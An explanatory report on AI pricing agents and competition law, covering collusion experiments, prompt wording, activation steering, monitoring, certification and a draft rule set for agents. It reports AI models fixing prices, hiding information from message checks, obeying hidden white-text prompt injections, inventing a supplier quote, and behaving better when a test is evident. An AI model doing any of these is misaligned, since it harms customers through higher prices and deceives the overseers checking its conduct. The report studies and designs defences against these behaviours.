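The prompt is the natural place for facts that only the deployer knows, such as which other machines it owns and whom the agent should ask for help. Deployers are also likely to put their rule against collusion there. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recommends considering this for pricing tools that use language models. It suggests "explicit anti-collusion constraints" and "linguistic stress testing", which means checking how a tool behaves when the wording of its prompt changes.

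Wording may matter even in a prompt that doesn't mention competition law. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two agents running on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. Prices depended on total supply, and each agent saw past prices and quantities but not its rival's profit or strategy. The study compared two prompts, neither of which told the agents to coordinate. One told them to outperform the competitor and use aggressive tactics, and the other replaced that language with phrases about efficient production and balancing supply and demand.

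Firms instructed to be efficient had each taken over one product by the second round, while those instructed to beat a rival had only partly specialized by the fifth. An instruction to be efficient sounds harmless, but it may lead firms to divide a market faster than an instruction to compete.

The evidence is thin, though. Each version ran for ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran report no repeat runs, so the difference could be chance. They also changed several phrases at once. They don't report the firms' costs, and if each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, specializing might have been good for customers. A deployer who relied on this result and told its agent to "dominate the market" would also be creating evidence for a monopolization case.

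A direct ban on collusion has had mixed results. In the main experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for 300 rounds. The researchers tried many ways to make them compete and ran each one 20 times.

| What the researchers did | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0.00 |
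| Monopoly benchmark | $1.93 | 1.00 |
| Told the agents to maximize profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Added that the government was monitoring their behavior and thoughts | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Told them to maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Added a definition of a cartel to that ban | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| Added a warning about fines to that ban | $1.96 | 0.21 |
| Replaced words like "price" and "profit" with symbols | $2.83 | −1.31 |
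| Had another copy of the model fine the sellers | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Changed the model's internal activity | $1.49 | 0.01 |

The ban made the sellers charge more, and when they were given the definition of a cartel, they charged more than a monopolist would. Because the ban also reduced their profits, an auditor who looked only at profits would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

The newer GPT-5.4 did much better, charging $1.55 when told to maximize profit and $1.47, the competitive price, when also told to avoid collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's price almost to cost. A deployer therefore has to test the instruction on the model it uses, and even an instruction that works stops protecting customers if A's owner deletes it.

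### Published rules and law-following AI

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. Because the developer writes them, they can specify what a model should do when a deployer asks for something illegal.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document plays a crucial part in training, though the model's outputs may not always match it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes the constitution as saying that Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as "an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law".

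That passage uses antitrust as an analogy for a rule about power. It doesn't cover how a vending agent should answer an email proposing a $2.10 price floor. Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all came out after January and still fixed prices in Andon Labs' games, whereas Opus 5.5 refused every time. Anthropic says some of its models for specialized uses don't fully fit the constitution, so a model built only for pricing might not follow it.

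OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, quotes the rule "Comply with applicable laws", which sits at the platform level and so outranks anything a deployer or user asks for. The August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers.

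The two companies differ on how far a model should act on its own judgment. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds that Anthropic encourages Claude to refuse when its values are at stake. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If A's owner asked for something lawful that would hurt customers, such as matching B's high price, Anthropic's approach seems to give the agent more room to object.

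*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to the rule about complying with laws. It argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. A human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, which stops an employer from profiting by delegating harmful work. An employee who fixed prices with B on the orders of A's owner could go to prison, but software can't, so the developer has to build in the refusal.

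*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a reason not to wait for a better solution. Researchers once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe, but that prediction hasn't come true.

But following the law may not be enough. Kolt and colleagues, who favor designing AI systems to obey the law, point out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Their example is large numbers of agents learning to get around safeguards against financial market manipulation. The certification paper similarly argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove. If agents can sustain it easily, the reason for tolerating it disappears, but an agent that follows the law would still be free to collude this way.

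The instruction to refuse illegal acts also depends on the agent being able to recognize them. It can recognize a proposal to fix prices, but it can't be sure about the joint ten-bottle pass, which a court would judge under the rule of reason, or about a high price that is lawful in Ohio but possibly an abuse of dominance in Germany. An agent that refused everything that might be illegal would turn down most joint projects. A general rule to obey the law works best for clear violations.

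### Training and steering

Training can teach an agent things that are hard to put into a rule. The developer supplies examples, rewards and penalties, and the model learns habits from them. For example, the developer can score A's agent as if B had stayed in the market, which changes what the agent learns to pursue without telling it anything about monopolization.

Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Linklaters, warn in *Agentic AI* that an agent may treat antitrust law as a side constraint on its real goal of making money. They recommend training agents to treat compliance as a core objective. But an agent learns whatever earns a good score. If the developer penalizes emails that look like collusion, the agent may learn to write innocent-looking emails while still colluding.

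Activation steering was the only method that made the small DeepSeek sellers compete. It changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, while the model is writing. The researchers began with ten games of 300 rounds. They played ten short continuations from each round to see whether profits rose or fell afterward, and picked the 50 rounds with the largest shifts toward collusion and the 50 with the largest shifts toward competition.

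Next, they averaged the activations from the model's reasoning in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates collusive rounds from competitive ones. They pushed the activations away from collusion at every step as the model wrote, at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The sellers then charged $1.49, two cents above the competitive price.

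The method also worked on five other models, all from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their profits ended close to the competitive level, although two of them still charged about $1.57. The method worked less well when only some sellers were steered. Steering just one of three sellers had no statistically significant effect on prices or profits. If A's developer steers its agent and the developers of two neighboring machines don't, customers may notice little difference.

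Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which a deployer renting a closed model doesn't have. Anyone with that access can reverse the steering. When the researchers pushed the same activations toward collusion, the price rose to $1.77 and the profit-gain index to 0.78. The certification paper therefore calls for any certified change of this kind to be hard to undo. Further training might last longer, but it costs more and may change abilities unrelated to pricing.

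A developer has to measure prices to confirm that steering worked, because reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough. The DeepSeek judge's estimate of the chance of collusion was 32% to 34% whether the sellers were competing or charging well above the competitive price. None of the seven judge models in a later panel tracked the change either.

### A separate check on actions

A separate program can stop an act before it happens. It could hold every email from A's agent to B until it has checked the email for prices, customers or bids. It could also check any figure the agent gives a supplier against A's invoices.

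The evidence for using another language model this way is weak. The certification paper tested a "Warden", a copy of the same DeepSeek model instructed to fine sellers just enough to keep prices low. With two sellers, the average price fell from $1.67 to $1.64. With three, it rose from $1.55 to $1.63. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The fines were probably too small to change the sellers' behavior. They took about 4% of the two sellers' profits, whereas sellers without a Warden earned about 23% more than they would have under competition. The Warden was also instructed to intervene as little as possible. If a check blocks an email, the agent can't pay a fine and send it anyway. The outside enforcement mechanism in *Institutional AI* brought a larger improvement.

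A check on emails can miss hidden messages. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. A's agent could similarly hide a price in a note about the shared power outlet. The deployer could limit such notes to a few fixed sentences, such as "the outlet has failed", which would leave little room to hide a price.

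Incoming text carries risks too. Prompers and colleagues describe prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. These can be as simple as white text on a white background. If B put "charge $2.10 from Monday" on its website in white text on white, customers would see nothing unusual, but A's agent might obey. To guard against this, a small program could copy B's current price from the page and pass only that number to the agent.

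None of this stops an agent that sends no message and raises its price because it expects B to follow. The checking program would detect a price change from $1.80 to $2.50, which a hot week could also cause. It would need an estimate of demand to tell the two causes apart.

### Certification before use

Certification would test the whole agent's behavior, including the combined effect of its prompt, training and checks. Under the rules the certification paper proposes, regulators would assume that reasoning agents collude unless the firms using them showed otherwise.

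The paper sets out what a full test would need but doesn't design one. The test cases should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them. The examiner should judge prices and profits instead of the agent's stated reasons. The agent should also price close to the competitive level. Otherwise the sellers with the cartel definition would pass, since their profits were almost exactly competitive even though their customers paid $2.07.

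The test opponents should include copies of the agent, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. An agent that competes against copies of itself may still accept the first invitation to collude from a model like Fable 5.

The number of tests matters as well. Let *f* be the share of invitations to collude that an agent accepts. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without accepting one is

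(1 − *f*)ⁿ

An agent that accepts 1% of invitations to fix prices passes ten tests about 90% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. If the developer copies it to 10,000 sites and each receives one invitation a month, the copies will enter about 100 agreements a month. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which a developer could run in simulation but a vending operator couldn't.

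The certificate would cover one prompt template, and changing the prompt or the model would void it. A's owner would need a new certificate after adding a sentence about efficiency, which seems sensible given how much wording can matter. But a vending operator constantly has to update the products and costs in its prompt. The template could leave blanks for those facts and keep everything about the agent's goals fixed.

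Passing a test also doesn't prove that the agent will behave the same way afterward. The paper cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. An agent may suspect a test without showing it in its text, so the paper proposes checking the agent's activations for that suspicion. After deployment, a regulator could also audit the agent's prices for regret.

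The paper defends certifying agents in simple simulated markets against the possible objection that results there are weak evidence about real markets. It argues that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market, where demand is unknown, and that real markets add things that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons. It also reports that random changes in demand didn't make the DeepSeek sellers compete.

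However, GPT-5.4's profit-gain index was only 0.20 with the plain profit prompt and zero with a ban on collusion, so the assumption that all such agents collude looks too strong. This supports testing each agent without presuming the result.

The proposed tests also check only for high prices. The CMA cites work by Nikandrova and Parekh showing that agents built on language models can learn to exclude rivals without being told to. The tests for certifying A's agent should therefore include a market where B is short of cash and another where C is about to enter, to see whether the agent cuts its price only when it can drive a rival out for good.

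### Responsibility for a failed safeguard

If A's agent breaks the law despite these safeguards, its deployer will usually be held responsible. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells British businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It advises them to train and test the agent, have a person check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. The guidance covers only consumer law, so it applies to A's refunds but not to A's deals with B.

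The CMA warns that a business may break competition law by following a price recommendation it could reasonably expect to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody told it so. Unlike American agencies, the CMA can also open a market investigation, which may let it fix a market where coordination has made prices too high without having to decide whether the sellers agreed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note by staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends asking whether a firm could have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Responsibility might then depend more on how the firm designed and supervised the agent than on what the firm intended. A deployer would have little defense if it had never tested its agent, and a better one if it had a record of 30,000 clean tests.

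Good safeguards may not reduce the penalty, though. Prompers and colleagues note that the European Commission and the CMA don't lower a fine because the company had a compliance program. A deployer gains most from a safeguard that prevents the violation.

### A draft specification

The following rules combine the legal tests with the fixes that the vending examples called for. They are addressed to the agent.

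1. Never propose, accept or carry out an arrangement with a competitor about prices, bids, output, products, customers or whom to deal with, either directly or through someone else. If you receive such a proposal, refuse in writing, tell your deployer and keep setting your own prices. You may agree on the price and quantity of goods that one of you really sells to the other on ordinary market terms, but never on what the buyer charges its own customers.

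2. Use only information about competitors that any customer could get. Don't tell competitors your costs, stock or future prices. If you supply a competitor, use its orders only to fill them. Don't count on a competitor to act as you do because it runs on the same model.

3. If your deployer and everyone else using copies of you together make at least 40% of the sales in the market named in your instructions, judge every plan by what it would earn if competitors stayed and competed as before. Offer competitors the same supply terms as similar customers who don't compete with you.

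4. Ask the reviewer before you make any other arrangement with a competitor, and before any plan that pays only because a competitor can't serve its customers. Don't go ahead without an answer. You may report faults and arrange delivery times without asking. Never take the chance of getting caught into account.

5. Don't lie to customers, suppliers, competitors or officials. Pay refunds and debts, and keep your promises unless rule 1 forbids them. Don't report a competitor without evidence, tamper with its equipment or pay anyone else to do so.

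The 40% in rule 3 is a judgment call. It matches the share below which the European Commission usually doesn't consider a firm dominant, but an American court would normally require a much larger share. Counting all the copies as one seller goes beyond the law in both places. This is meant to stop 200 small operators from jointly keeping a newcomer out of a city.

The limit on information in rule 2 also has a drawback. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that loose rules on sharing information can help cartels, while strict ones can discourage legitimate cooperation. A and B might waste less stock if they shared their sales forecasts. This specification doesn't allow that, but the loss seems small for two vending machines.

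The developer should train the agent on all five rules and build rule 3 into its score. A separate program should check messages and payments against rules 1 and 5, and keep confidential data away from the agent under rule 2. It should also hold any deal that needs the reviewer's approval until the reviewer gives it, because the agent may not recognize every case that rule 4 covers. The prompt should name the market, the reviewer and the businesses under common ownership.

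### A price-floor invitation

Suppose B's agent writes that neither operator should sell below $2.10, "to stabilize the market". A's agent can decide this under Rule 1 without information about costs or market shares. It refuses, tells its owner and keeps charging $1.80.

The rule also covers invitations passed on by a drinks supplier and invitations that a previous agent has already accepted. In the second case, rule 5 would normally require A's agent to keep the promise, but rule 1 takes precedence.

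The result is less clear if B puts up a sign reading "All drinks $2.10 from Monday". The sign gives customers useful notice, and A's agent is allowed to read it because any customer can. B hasn't asked A for anything. If A's agent waits until Monday and charges $2.10 too, it is hard to call that an arrangement. Rule 2 stops A from posting a sign about its own future price in response, but not from following B's price.

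### A conditional wholesale offer

A has found bottles for $1.40 and can resell them to B for $1.45. A's agent drafts an offer to supply B only if B charges customers at least $2.50. Rule 1 allows the $1.45 price but forbids the condition, because the condition concerns what the buyer charges its own customers. The agent breaks the rule by proposing the condition, whether or not B accepts. Under American law, the answer might depend on B's acceptance.

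A might offer the bottles without the condition and later stop supplying B because B's retail price is too low. If A has at least 40% of the relevant sales, rule 3 forbids cutting B off unless A would also cut off a school cafeteria in B's position. If A's share is below 40%, rule 3 doesn't apply, but rule 4 requires the agent to ask the reviewer if the only gain comes from leaving B without stock.

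Suppose the offer has no terms on retail prices but requires B to buy at least 50 bottles a day, which is all B sells. A may only want to fill its delivery van. But the requirement may also keep other wholesalers from serving the site, and it gives A control over all of B's stock. Rule 1 permits competitors to agree on quantities for a real sale only on ordinary terms. The agent can't tell whether these terms are ordinary, so it should send the offer to the reviewer under rule 4. The reviewer's answer depends on how many other suppliers B could use and how long the contract lasts.

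### An invented quote

A pays $1.35 for a soda, but its agent is about to tell a new supplier that it pays $1.00. Opus 5.5 did this in a game where it never colluded. Rules 1 to 4 don't cover this, but Rule 5 forbids it, and the checking program can catch it by comparing the email with A's latest invoice.

The program would have more trouble checking "I can't pay more than $1.20", because no invoice shows what A is willing to pay. Human buyers often bluff like this, and courts rarely treat it as fraud. Rule 5 still forbids the statement if it is false. This puts A at little disadvantage, since its agent can offer $1.20 without claiming that this is its limit.

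The same rule applies when a machine takes a customer's money but doesn't dispense the bottle. The agent owes the refund even if there is no penalty for ignoring the customer's email. Whether it owes a refund to a customer who complains that the soda was too sweet depends on A's refund policy and local consumer law, so the deployer has to give the agent both.

### Silent price matching

Both machines charge $2.50, and the competitive price is $1.80. A's agent reads B's price each morning and charges the same. It has never written to B and doesn't know which model B uses. It keeps its price at $2.50 because B has matched every price cut within a day.

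No rule in the draft decides this case. A and B have no arrangement, so rule 1 doesn't apply. B's price is on the front of its machine, so rule 2 allows A to use it. Rule 3 deals with weakening a competitor, but a high price at A's machine helps B. Under rule 4, the agent has nothing to refer, because it isn't making a deal or preventing B from serving anyone. Rule 5 is satisfied because the agent hasn't lied or broken a promise.

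American courts would reach the same result. A certifier that followed the certification paper would fail the agent, because its price is 70 cents above the competitive level. For the agent to pass, the developer would have to add a sixth rule, such as never charging more than the price that would earn the most if competitors kept their current prices. That would eventually halve A's profit, so few owners will choose an agent with the rule unless the law requires it.
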